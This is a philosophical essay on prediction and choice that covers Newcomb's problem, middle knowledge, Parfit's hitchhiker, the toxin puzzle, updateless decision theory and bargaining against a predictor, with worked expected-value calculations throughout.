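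Simple foreknowledge could still help the seller if it concerned something that didn't depend on the price. For example, if the seller foresaw that the only rival shop would close on Friday whatever happened, it might be wise to wait until Saturday.

### Learning from past sales

Most real sellers would base their forecasts on records of what people did when they were offered a certain price. But the seller needs to know what people would do if the seller chose the price, and the two can differ widely.

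Suppose there are 100 keen buyers, who would pay up to $80, and 100 casual ones, who would pay up to $60. Earlier salespeople, who could usually tell them apart, asked 90 keen buyers and 10 casual ones for $80, and everyone else for $60. In their records, 90 percent of the people asked for $80 accepted, as did everyone asked for $60. A program that used these rates as its conditional forecasts would predict earnings of 0.9 × $80 = $72 per customer from asking $80, against $60 from asking $60. But if it asked everyone for $80, only the keen half would buy, and it would earn $40 per customer.

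The records and percentages were accurate, but the forecasts failed because the program changed how prices were matched to customers. The program could avoid this by setting some prices at random, or by recording whatever the salespeople had noticed about each buyer.

Customers may also respond differently once the forecasts guide the offers. A buyer who discovers that refusing today brings a lower price tomorrow has a new reason to refuse. The economist Robert Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that patterns in how people behaved under an old government policy may disappear under a new one, because people adjust to it.

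### Do the objections reach a machine?

The grounding objection is easy to answer if the machine predicts from causes. If the buyer has $70 and never borrows, those facts make it true that she would refuse to pay $80, even if nobody ever asks her to. A machine that runs a copy of her can instead try all three prices on the copy. The copy's answers are real events, but they happen in the copy's history, so they support conclusions about the buyer only if the two are alike in the ways that affect their answers.

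A forecast based on causes is conditional on what the predictor does. Hunt observes that if God worked out the future from present conditions, each conclusion would hold only "so long as I do nothing to interfere". Likewise, the seller can't work out whether the buyer will buy until the price is settled.

Adams's argument poses less of a problem here too. The machine's forecast influences the price, so the forecast is prior to the buyer's choice. But if the machine can be wrong, its forecast is consistent with her refusing, and step 8 doesn't apply to it. Any threat to her freedom would come from whatever determines her answer, not from the forecast.

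The case is different if her choice is partly a matter of chance. Suppose chance settles the most she will pay, with a 30 percent probability that it is $80, 50 percent that it is $60, 15 percent that it is $40, and 5 percent that she won't buy at any of these prices. Her probability of accepting is then 95 percent at $40, 80 percent at $60 and 30 percent at $80. The machine should ask $60, because the average takings are

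- $40: 0.95 × $40 = $38
- $60: 0.80 × $60 = $48
- $80: 0.30 × $80 = $24.

A seller with middle knowledge would know how the chance would turn out on this occasion, and so could always ask the most the buyer would pay. That seller would make 0.3 × $80 + 0.5 × $60 + 0.15 × $40 = $60 on average. The extra $12 comes from knowing facts that the buyer's present state doesn't settle. If the grounding objection is right, no such facts exist before the seller asks, and a perfect scan of her brain would reveal only the probabilities.

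Dean Zimmerman, as Koons reports, finds such facts suspicious. Suppose a person faces the same kind of choice 1,000 times. If there is one truth about what they would do in that kind of situation, they will choose the same way every time, and their choices will not look undetermined. A machine that gave the buyer an 80 percent chance of accepting would instead forecast about 800 acceptances. Molinists can avoid Zimmerman's result by allowing a separate conditional for each occasion, but they must then explain how the occasions differ.

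It is also unclear whether chance would make the buyer freer. Climenhaga and Rubio discuss Garcia, whose decisions depend on where a tiny ball lands on a roulette wheel in his head. They think he isn't free if the ball's landing merely happens to him, but may be free if the landing simply is his making a decision. The seller's calculation is the same in both cases.

### Steering people by choosing their circumstances

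A God with middle knowledge never has to force anyone. If Smith would take a bribe on a Tuesday but not on a Wednesday, God can control whether he takes it by choosing the day it is offered. Zimmerman worries that if nothing about Smith's situation determines what he does, his choice might vary with some tiny event in a distant galaxy that has no effect on him. God could then get the choice he wanted by moving a speck of dust. Koons thinks a person God could steer this way would no longer be making a real difference.

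Selecting circumstances isn't always objectionable. When the seller asks $60 instead of $80, the lower price gives the buyer a better reason to buy, and she can weigh it. A speck of dust gives her no reason to buy. Many cases fall between the two. For example, a seller might learn that the buyer agrees to higher prices when she is tired, and so wait until evening to call her.

Climenhaga and Rubio would ask whether everything the tired buyer does that influences her choice is fully explained by things outside her. In one of their examples, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly and decide to kill White, and Plum isn't free. In another, Plum had secretly paid them to press it because he feared losing his nerve, and he seems responsible. By this test, the buyer may still be free, since tiredness rarely determines what someone does. But her freedom doesn't make the seller's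 conduct fair, and a seller who forecasts well enough can take advantage of people who choose freely.

### A predictor that forecasts its own moves

Cohen argues that middle knowledge would leave God unable to deliberate. If there are truths about what every person would do, there should also be truths about what God would do, such as "if these conditionals about people were true, God would create this world". Molina and Flint hold that God's own decision makes such truths true. Cohen sees no good reason to treat God differently from anyone else, since Molinists say that Roy can freely order pizza even though it was true, independently of his will, that he would order it.

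If the God of Molinism knows, before deciding anything, which conditionals about people are true and what he would do if they were, then he already knows which world he will create. Cohen holds that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something if they are certain they will do it, so this God cannot deliberate.

Molina tried to block the first step by holding that God can know what a creature would do because God's intellect infinitely surpasses the creature, but that it doesn't surpass God's own will. Even Flint finds this doctrine "murky and unhelpful". A Molinist might reply instead that God doesn't need to deliberate, since he can see at once which world is best. Cohen answers that there may be no best world, because several could be tied or there could always be a better one. God would then still have to weigh reasons.

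The principle about certainty is as open to dispute here as it was for people who predict themselves. Cohen's argument also depends on God being completely certain, and few machines would be. But a program that forecasts its own moves can choose badly without being certain. Suppose the seller's program predicts from its past behavior that it will quote $40, prepares an invoice for $40, and then quotes $40 because the invoice is ready. The forecast comes true, and the seller never learns that the buyer would have paid $60.

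The program can avoid this by treating all three prices as open while it forecasts the buyer's response to each. It should then compare the prices and forecast its own choice from the result. Cohen gives a similar reason for thinking that a God with simple foreknowledge can deliberate. Such a God has always known what he will do, but his decision explains that knowledge.

The program may still need to forecast its later moves. If it would cut the price to $40 tomorrow after a refusal today, that affects how much it can expect from asking $60 now, especially if the buyer can foresee the cut. Using this forecast isn't circular, because what the program would do after a refusal doesn't settle what it will ask today.

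## Should you commit yourself before the prediction is made?

If you know that someone will forecast your choice, you may be able to influence the forecast. For example, if a predictor will scan your brain tomorrow, anything you do today to change how you will choose may also change what the scan shows.

### What a binding is worth

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 percent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and you would take both boxes if left to yourself. Before the scan, you can sign a contract that would cost you everything you own if you took the $1,000. The predictor will know about the contract. You can then expect $900,000 if you sign and $101,000 if you don't, as in Craig's calculation.

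The contract is worth $799,000. Under CDT, you should sign it at any lower price, because signing causes the predictor to expect you to take only the closed box. Under EDT, you should also sign if you might otherwise take both boxes, but you gain nothing from the contract if you are sure to take only the closed one. In the transparent game, however, followers of EDT take both boxes when they can see the million, so they need the contract as much as followers of CDT do.

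CDT gives you no reason to sign a commitment after the predictor has made its forecast, because signing can no longer affect what is in the box. Thinking the problem through can't affect it by then either. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal insists that participants must have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast.

Many people who take one box seem to have commitment in mind. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers among the undergraduates he taught followed EDT. Many argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to put in the million, and agreed that this reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent. That is good advice for someone who can still commit before the prediction, but it doesn't show what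 you should do if you never committed, or if you made a resolution that you can still break.

In the online discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough?*, one participant argues that FDT amounts to CDT plus the ability to commit in advance. Another replies that it is easy to describe a Newcomb problem in which you have no chance to commit. For example, a follower of CDT misses the chance if the predictor scans them before they have heard of the boxes.

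### A promise in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers a stranger, the only other driver around, a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until he gets there. In the example, he is a hopeless liar and never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he won't. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert. Parfit can't solve the problem by deciding now to keep his promise, because "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do."

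This case is now known as Parfit's hitchhiker, and the stranger is a predictor. Suppose the lift is worth $1,000,000 to you, the reward is $1,000, and the stranger is right 90 percent of the time, both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't. Someone who would pay can expect 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and someone who wouldn't can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. It is better to be someone who would pay even if the stranger is right only slightly more than half the time.

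When you have to choose whether to pay, you are already home and know what the stranger predicted, just as you know the prediction in Newcomb's problem when you can see the million. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000, since paying would neither cause the lift nor give you new evidence of it. Followers of either theory who can't commit to paying beforehand will therefore usually spend the night in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the case to argue for FDT, which recommends paying.

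Parfit used it to examine the theory that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. He calls this theory "indirectly self-defeating", because people who never act against their own interests can end up worse off than people who sometimes do. But he denies that it fails in its own terms, because it implies that such people should become more trustworthy if they can. Someone who did would pay the stranger. Under the theory, paying would be irrational even though it was rational to become someone who would pay.

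### Paid to intend

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers you $1,000,000, to be paid tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

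You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But when it is time to drink, the money will already be in your account or it won't, so you will have no reason to drink. You can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Your son suggests binding yourself, perhaps with a contract to give all your money to your least favorite political party if you don't drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and hired killers.

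Kavka concludes that forming the intention is impossible or extremely difficult. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an order you could simply give yourself at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. You can't form an intention just because having it would be rewarded, any more than you can form a belief for that reason.

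The puzzle also arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) analyzes a version in which you state your intention and a fallible lie detector tests the statement. He puts the accuracy of present methods at 70 to 80 percent. At 75 percent, someone who sincerely intends to drink has a 75 percent chance of getting the million, compared with 25 percent for someone who lies. A sincere intention is therefore worth $500,000 more on average than a lie, minus whatever you would pay to avoid a day's illness if you go on to drink.

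In Parfit's case the stranger has to foresee what you will do, whereas Kavka's scanner only has to detect what you intend tonight. A stranger who is good at foreseeing what people do will drive away from anyone who is going to break their promise, even someone who sincerely means to keep it and will change their mind later. If you sincerely intended to drink and then changed your mind over breakfast, the scanner would have made no mistake, and you would keep the million and escape the illness, but you can't arrange this in advance.

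### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million, since there was no million in the box when they chose. He calls one-boxers "pre-rewarded" to make clear that taking one box did not produce the reward.

Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concludes that they needn't. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave a million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. If you believe this, making that choice would be excellent news, so EDT recommends it, which contradicts the description of it as the choice that EDT condemns. The game is therefore impossible, and a predictor can't openly reward the choice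 that EDT condemns in the way Newcomb's predictor rewards the choice that CDT condemns. Lewis calls the result "a standoff", in which each side can consistently keep its own view of what the money proves.

His proof is about what choosers expect when they choose, so followers of EDT are still open to the taunt in the transparent game. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that they end up poor there too, and that someone who would leave the visible $1,000 could ask them why they aren't rich.

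Greene thinks the dispute is about what to compare. In a version he takes from James Joyce, a psychologist predicts on Friday whether you will refuse a $1,000 bill, and pays $1,000,000 into your account if he predicts that you will. On Monday he offers you the bill. If you imagine an experiment that varies only what people do on Monday, accepting makes everyone $1,000 richer. If the experiment instead varies the decision theories people use, those whose theory recommends refusing usually have the million. Refusing the bill, which Greene mentions the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls "insane", will baffle anyone who considers only the first experiment.

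This explains why both sides think results support them. It doesn't settle what to do on Monday, when you can still decide whether to take the bill but can't change which theory you were using on Friday.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that writers often call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. It proposes comparing the results if each theory were enforced on a whole population, perhaps through education. By this measure, under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one, personal decision theory, in which you choose the act that you estimate would do the most for you in particular. In Newcomb's problem, the results would depend on when people were taught. If teachers persuaded everyone, before the scans, to take one box, average winnings would rise from $101,000 to $900,000. If they did this after the predictor had filled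 the boxes, everyone they persuaded would lose $1,000.

Other philosophers doubt that riches are the right test of rationality. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe concludes that rational people stand out by the wealth they create over the long run, not the wealth they have. *Richness and rationality* agrees with Lewis that the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

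### Keeping to a plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, goes further than Parfit and argues that keeping the promise is itself rational. In his main example, your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's a week later. Your neighbor will help you if you can sincerely assure them that you will help in return. You are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so you would lose nothing by breaking your word. If you always choose the act with the best consequences from then on, you won't return the help. Your neighbor knows this and won't help you, so you both harvest alone.

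Gauthier argues that this way of deliberating can't be rational because it defeats its own aim. You can't sincerely assure someone that you will do something if you believe you will have good enough reason not to. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by all its consequences, including the acts it selects and the assurances it lets you give. By that standard, the best way of deliberating leads you to keep useful assurances, and an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. On his view, you should therefore help your neighbor and, by the same reasoning, pay the stranger.

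Gauthier would also drink the toxin, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He points out that, if the billionaire allowed it, you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. Making up your mind to drink is an easier way to get the same million.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the most prominent dissenters from Kavka's verdict. McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" concerns people whose later preferences conflict with their earlier plans. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what they will prefer later and rejects any plan they expect to abandon. In the desert, this person wouldn't bother to promise. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because they adopted it. McClennen argues that people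 who can cooperate with their later selves do better by their own standards, so this ability is part of rationality.

Lewis partly disagreed with Gauthier. In *Devil's Bargains*, which discusses nuclear deterrence, he accepts that it may be "rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior". On this view, you should, if you can, become someone who would drink the toxin, but drinking it is still irrational. Gauthier objects that rational people would then have to find a way around their own rationality.

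Lewis's argument seems stronger. A disposition can be worth having even if it leads to some foolish acts, as Parfit had already seen. Gauthier's proposal defines those acts as rational, but a person holding the glass of toxin still gains nothing by drinking it. Someone who can't bring themselves to do what they believe is irrational would be better off believing Gauthier, since the stranger would then drive them home, but that benefit isn't evidence that his theory is true.

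### Choosing as if you had learned nothing

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the website LessWrong in 2009. Most theories tell you to revise your probabilities in light of what you have learned and then pick the best act. Under UDT, you keep the probabilities you had before the evidence arrived, use them to find the best policy, and do whatever that policy prescribes for the situation you are in. If P(w) is the earlier probability of a possible world w, and U(π, w) is how well policy π would turn out there, you choose the π with the highest total

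Σ P(w) × U(π, w).

Under UDT, you act as if you had already made every commitment that would have been worth making. So you pay the stranger, and you take one box whether or not you can see the million.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong a few months before Dai proposed UDT, is a hard test for the theory. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed tails. The coin has landed tails, so the predictor asks you for the $100, and you will never play again.

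If the predictor is never wrong, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

before the toss, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, paying was worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − $50 = $4,450 and refusing was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500. Paying was the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.5 percent of the time. UDT therefore tells you to hand over the $100. CDT and EDT tell you to keep it, although a follower of either theory would have been glad to sign a binding agreement before the toss.

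Keeping a commitment is harder to justify here than in Parfit's desert. The person who pays the stranger got home because they are someone who pays, but the person who pays after tails has gained nothing from being that sort of person, and would have gained only if the coin had landed heads. A defender of UDT can reply that before the toss you would have wanted yourself to pay, and that you have since learned only that the coin landed tails, which you always knew was possible. That explains why you should have bound yourself beforehand. But if you didn't, and you care only about money you might actually receive, it is hard to see why you should pay now.

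Gauthier ran into a similar difficulty with his farmers. He supposes that returning your neighbor's help will leave you with a payoff of 8 if you are lucky, which has an 80 percent chance, and 0 if you aren't. Harvesting alone gives you 5. An assurance that you will return the help whether or not you are lucky is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so it looks worth giving. Your neighbor would refuse a promise to help only if you are lucky. They get 10 if you return the help, 0 if you don't, and 9 from harvesting alone, so that promise would be worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to them. But if you give the full assurance and are unlucky, keeping it leaves you with 0, when you would have had 5 by harvesting alone.

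Gauthier once held that you should keep an assurance even if it turns out badly, because it was rational to give. By 1994 he thought this meant ignoring what you had learned since giving it. He proposed that you should keep an unlucky assurance if it belongs to a general policy that still leaves you better off than having no such policy. By this test, you would refuse to pay in a single counterfactual mugging, but you might pay in one of a long series. Over 100 games with a perfect predictor, a person who always pays can expect to gain 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000. Gauthier admits that no rule for choosing will look best from every point in time.

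UDT also needs a point in time from which to judge policies, and its advice can change with that point. Paying looks best from just before the toss. But suppose you judge from earlier, when you didn't know which predictors you would meet. You might have met a second one that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If your chances of meeting the first and second were a and b, paying was worth 4,950a and refusing was worth 10,000b. Paying was then better only if you were more than about twice as likely to meet the first predictor as the second. You have now met the first, but under UDT you can't use that fact to change a and b.

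The starting point is even harder to choose when the prediction problem involves mathematics. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the predictor checks a certain distant digit of π and asks you for $100 if it is odd. Before anyone calculated the digit, you would have given odd and even equal chances, and from that starting point you should pay. But someone who knew all of mathematics would have known that the digit was odd and that a policy of paying was a certain loss. To apply UDT, you have to decide whether to set aside the result of a calculation as you would other evidence.

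### What commitment can cost

If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, one in ten people who sign a contract to take one box will find that box empty and leave with nothing. In the transparent game, a contract with no exceptions would make them leave behind $1,000 that they can see. Gauthier's rule would let them take it, because keeping the resolution would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. This exception needn't reduce anyone's chance of the million if the predictor forecasts only what people would do when they see a full box.

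Circumstances can also change after you have bound yourself. For example, the organizers might raise the small prize from $1,000 to $2,000,000 after the predictor has made its forecast. You would then expect $2,100,000 if you were still free to take both boxes, but only $900,000 if an unbreakable contract held you to one. If the chance of such a rise is above about 40 percent, you are better off not signing. Alternatively, you could add a clause that frees you if the small prize exceeds $1,000,000. A predictor that thought a rise unlikely would still expect you to take one box. But a clause that freed you whenever you had a good reason would be useless, because a follower of CDT always thinks there is a good reason to take both.

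Gauthier tries to say which changes of mind are reasonable. If you promise to meet someone no matter what, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, he thinks you may break the promise, because you would have done better to promise nothing. But if you offer $100 for something that is worth that much to you, and then discover that the seller would have taken $50, he thinks you should still pay the full $100. If people paid only when they thought they had got the best possible deal, nobody would trust their offers.

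A commitment is also wasted if the predictor can't see it. Let v be the chance that the predictor notices your contract. If it doesn't, assume that it treats you as the two-boxer you would otherwise have been, and leaves the box empty 90 percent of the time. Signing then increases your expected winnings by

800,000v − 1,000.

This is $799,000 if the predictor is certain to notice. If signing is free, it is worthwhile when v is above one in 800. But a predictor that relies on last year's library records won't learn anything from a contract you sign today, so signing would only cost you $1,000. A private resolution is even harder to detect, and a predictor that did detect it would have to judge whether you would keep it.

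### Power over the forecast and power over your character

The telephone argument includes the premise that nobody has control over the past. Binding yourself before the forecast is compatible with that premise, because you are changing only what comes later, including your own conduct and the forecast. If you wait until you are in front of the boxes, you need the much more disputed idea that a past forecast can depend on a present choice to justify taking one box. The two cases are easy to confuse because "people who are disposed to take one box usually get the million" is true both before and after the forecast. Beforehand, it is a reason to acquire that disposition, but afterwards it is only evidence of who was fortunate.

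Aristotle made a similar distinction about character in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Once you have thrown a stone you can't get it back, but it was up to you whether to throw it. He thought unjust people can likewise be responsible for what they have become, even if they can no longer change it just by wishing to.

Some philosophers try to join the two kinds of power by arguing that the choice begins before the forecast. Neal reports Wolfgang Spohn's view that you have in effect decided before the prediction, even if you have never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals the view you already had. Viger, Hoefer and Viger compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball is in flight. They argue that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, and that this links the choice to how the predictor forecast it.

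Neal objects that people can think again and reach a different conclusion. The golf swing also suggests a limit to the argument. A golfer who plans to stop at the moment of impact will probably hit the ball badly, just as someone who plans not to drink the toxin can't intend to drink it. But once the ball has gone, stopping the swing doesn't shorten the shot. The comparison shows why you should intend to follow through, but not whether you lose anything if you don't.

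How much your earlier character matters depends on what the prediction is based on. Suppose you were a committed two-boxer when a machine scanned you, but a conversation on the way to the boxes persuades you to take only one. The machine probably left the closed box empty, whereas a God who sees the choice itself would have foreseen the conversation and put in the million. If you instead sincerely resolve to take one box but change your mind at the last moment, the machine may well have put in the million, but God will have left the box empty. So you need to become a reliable one-boxer before the machine scans you, whereas an early commitment helps with God only by making you more likely to take one box when the time comes.

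If a perfectly binding contract makes taking the second box impossible, you made your choice when you signed, and arguments about dominance come too late. According to Neal, J. L. Mackie similarly called it "idle" to ask what someone should do when their earlier character fully determines their choice, but he softened this for cases where character leaves some room for a different choice. Neal's own participants are free in the ordinary sense, which he thinks is compatible with their choices being determined.

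"Idle" seems too strong even for someone whose character does determine the choice. They may not know what they will conclude, and they still have to think to reach a conclusion, as Chrysippus's answer to the idle argument implies. Advice can also help determine what they do, but if it reaches them only after the scan, it can't causally affect the forecast.

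## Who gains in bargaining when one side foresees the other's moves?

Most writing on Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor follows a fixed rule and wants nothing from you, as Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In bargaining, the predictor has interests of its own, so it has to decide how to use its forecast, and you can allow for that when you choose.

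### The paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Suppose you are one driver and the other is a predictor that can't be wrong about you. The first number in each cell is the outcome's rank for the predictor and the second is its rank for you, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | You swerve | You drive straight |
|---|---|---|
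| The predictor swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| The predictor drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the predictor foresees that you will swerve, it will drive straight, because it prefers 4 to 3. If it foresees that you will drive straight, it will swerve, because it prefers 2 to 1. Swerving therefore gets you 2 and driving straight gets you 4, so you should drive straight, which the predictor will foresee and respond to by swerving.

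The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in a 1983 book chapter, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. It depends on your knowing that the predictor can foresee your move, since otherwise you might swerve for fear of a crash. The predictor must also make its best reply to whatever it foresees, because you would swerve if you knew it would drive straight regardless. Finally, the predictor must want to avoid the crash, which could kill even an all-knowing driver, as Gizmodo notes in its retelling with an omniscient alien.

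A predictor with foresight is in the same position as a player who moves second. In the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one participant observes that the result would be the same if you showed the predictor your move and left the room. Moving second is a disadvantage in Chicken, but in many games it is harmless or helpful. There are 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that only Chicken and five others let the foreseen player get their best outcome at the predictor's expense. In two more, the foreseen player gets their second-best outcome and still does better than the predictor, although another outcome would be better for both.

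Brams escapes the paradox by changing the rules. After the initial choices, either player may switch, then the other may respond, and so on until someone prefers to stop. Suppose you have both swerved, which gives each of you 3, and the predictor considers switching to "straight" to get 4. You would then switch to "straight" too, leaving you both at 1. The predictor would do better to swerve again and accept 2, which would give you 4. It can work this out in advance, so it stays at 3, and by the same reasoning so do you.

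Driving straight from the start no longer guarantees you a payoff of 4 either. The predictor could respond by switching to straight, and you would then have to swerve and accept 2. You could prevent this only by swerving first, which would give each of you 3.

This works only if the players can leave the worst outcome. Two governments that have both mobilized their armies can still withdraw them, but two drivers who have collided can't undo the crash. Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox can't be resolved in "normal games", where each player chooses once. Jordan seems right about those games, since Brams avoids the paradox by replacing the game with a different one. Even then, further moves may not resolve another paradox that Brams (2007) describes in the second edition of *Superior Beings*.

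Jordan adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can put a player at a disadvantage. But omniscience also has advantages. When players each try to do what is best for the others, they can all end up worse off, and an omniscient player would always avoid this.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the predictor has 100 units to divide with you and makes you a single offer in whole units. You each get your share if you accept and nothing if you refuse. The predictor foresees the lowest offer you would accept and makes that offer.

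| The lowest offer you would accept | You get | The predictor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |

This is harder for you than Chicken. Once the predictor has swerved, you have no reason to regret driving straight. But to get 40 here, you must be someone who would refuse 39, even though refusing would leave you with nothing. A follower of CDT or EDT who hasn't committed beforehand would accept any offer, and so gets 1.

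Foresight can still be worth a lot to the predictor. Suppose that half of all responders refuse less than 40 and the other half accept anything. Someone who can't tell them apart does best by offering everyone 40, which earns 60 each time, because offering everyone 1 would earn only 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average. A predictor can offer 40 to the first group and 1 to the second, which earns 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 99 = 79.5 on average. The seller who knew what each buyer would pay gained in the same way. The predictor loses this advantage if people learn about its foresight and raise their minimums, and it would earn only 1 if everyone refused less than 99.

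### What the predictor can do about it

The predictor might stop adjusting its offers and offer everyone 1. In this table, its share comes first.

| | You accept anything | You refuse less than 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor offers the least you would accept | 99, 1 | 60, 40 |
| The predictor always offers 1 | 99, 1 | 0, 0 |

If you learn of this policy while you can still change your minimum, you should accept any amount, since even 1 is better than nothing. But if your minimum is already fixed at 40, neither of you will yield and you will both get nothing.

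Whether the predictor gains by always offering 1 therefore depends on how many responders can still adapt. Let s be the share who will refuse any offer below 40 whatever the predictor does. Assume that the others will also refuse less than 40 if the predictor adjusts its offers, but will accept any offer if it doesn't adjust them. Adjusting earns the predictor 60 from each responder, while always offering 1 earns an average of 99(1 − s). Always offering 1 is therefore better when s is below about 39 percent.

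The predictor might try to do better by forecasting how each person would respond to the fixed policy and using it only on those who would give in. But then you would benefit from being someone who wouldn't give in, and the predictor would face the original problem again.

The predictor could also decline to forecast your minimum. If you know it hasn't made that forecast, you know that raising your minimum can't raise its offer. But you have to be able to verify this, and the predictor has to resist looking later. Kovařík and colleagues show how hard that can be with a game in which one player can simulate the other by running a copy of it to learn its move. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

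| | The other player chooses left | The other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| The simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player should choose left, which is better for them whatever the simulator does. The simulator then chooses down and gets 2. But if the other player expects the simulator to run the copy and make its best reply, they are choosing between 1 for left and 2 for right. They choose right, and the simulator gets only 1. If someone paid the simulator a little to run the copy, it would always be better off running it, whatever the other player had chosen. The good outcome would then disappear, even though nobody forced the simulator to look. The same happens in Chicken, where paying a player to simulate removes the equilibrium that favors that player. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither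 player could improve on by changing only their own.)

An omniscient God can't decline to look in the ordinary sense. Hunt suggested that God might have some knowledge without consulting it, but a rival would have to be sure that God wouldn't consult it later.

The predictor's remaining option is to refuse to play. If it can earn 30 elsewhere, it won't accept less than 30 from you, so you can get at most 70. This needs no commitment, because the predictor does better by leaving than by accepting less. If it has no alternative, it loses 60 by refusing, and it gains only if the prospect of refusal makes you lower your minimum. A participant in the online discussion thinks the obvious conclusion is that God doesn't play Chicken. Another suggests that God might punish people who exploit his foresight. Someone points out in reply that if he valued punishing them enough, the payoffs would be different,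 so it would no longer be the same game.

### Threats against someone who ignores them

Being predictable can also protect you. Suppose someone can demand 30 units from you and threaten to do you 50 units of harm if you refuse, but would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. If they foresee that you would give in, they gain 30 by threatening you. If they foresee that you would refuse, they can only lose, so they leave you alone. Jonah's warning to Nineveh worked because the people who heard it changed their ways, and there is much less reason to threaten people who won't change theirs.

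This protection depends on the forecast. Suppose the threatener wrongly expects you to pay. The threat has now arrived, and refusing may cost you 50 when paying would cost 30. Let e be the chance of a mistake, whichever kind of person you are, and assume that the threatener always carries out threats that fail. A policy of refusing then costs you 50e on average. A policy of paying costs 30(1 − e), since a mistaken threatener leaves you alone. Refusing is the better policy if

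50e < 30(1 − e),

which means that e is below 37.5 percent. If the threat would do you 1,000 units of harm, the limit falls to about 2.9 percent. A small risk of error can therefore make it too dangerous to ignore severe threats, even if you would receive very few of them.

Ignoring threats also fails against someone who threatens everyone regardless of the forecast, just as a minimum of 40 fails against a predictor that always offers 1. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a threat. Your refusal to accept less than 40 harms the predictor unless it pays you more, so it could call your minimum a threat and resolve to ignore it. You could call its low offer a threat to leave you with nothing. If both ignore what they see as threats, they are back to two rigid policies. To avoid this, they need some agreement about what division is fair.

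### When foresight helps both sides

A predictor and the person whose moves they foresee don't always compete over who gives way. In a trust problem, the predictor's foresight can let the two make a deal that would otherwise be too risky.

In the main example of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. If the company has instructed the AI to cooperate, she and the company will make $50,000 and split it. If it has instructed the AI to defect, the company will take all $150,000. Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

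Simulation makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't make the company completely honest. If the company always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then it would want to defect. In the equilibrium that improves on walking away, the company defects 7 percent of the time, while Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. In thousands of dollars, her average gains are

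- trusting blindly: 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25
- simulating: 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25.

The company also does equally well either way, since cooperating earns it $25,000 and defecting earns it $150,000 one time in six. Neither Alice nor the company can gain by changing strategy, and both do better than if Alice had walked away. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the company would defect only 1 percent of the time.

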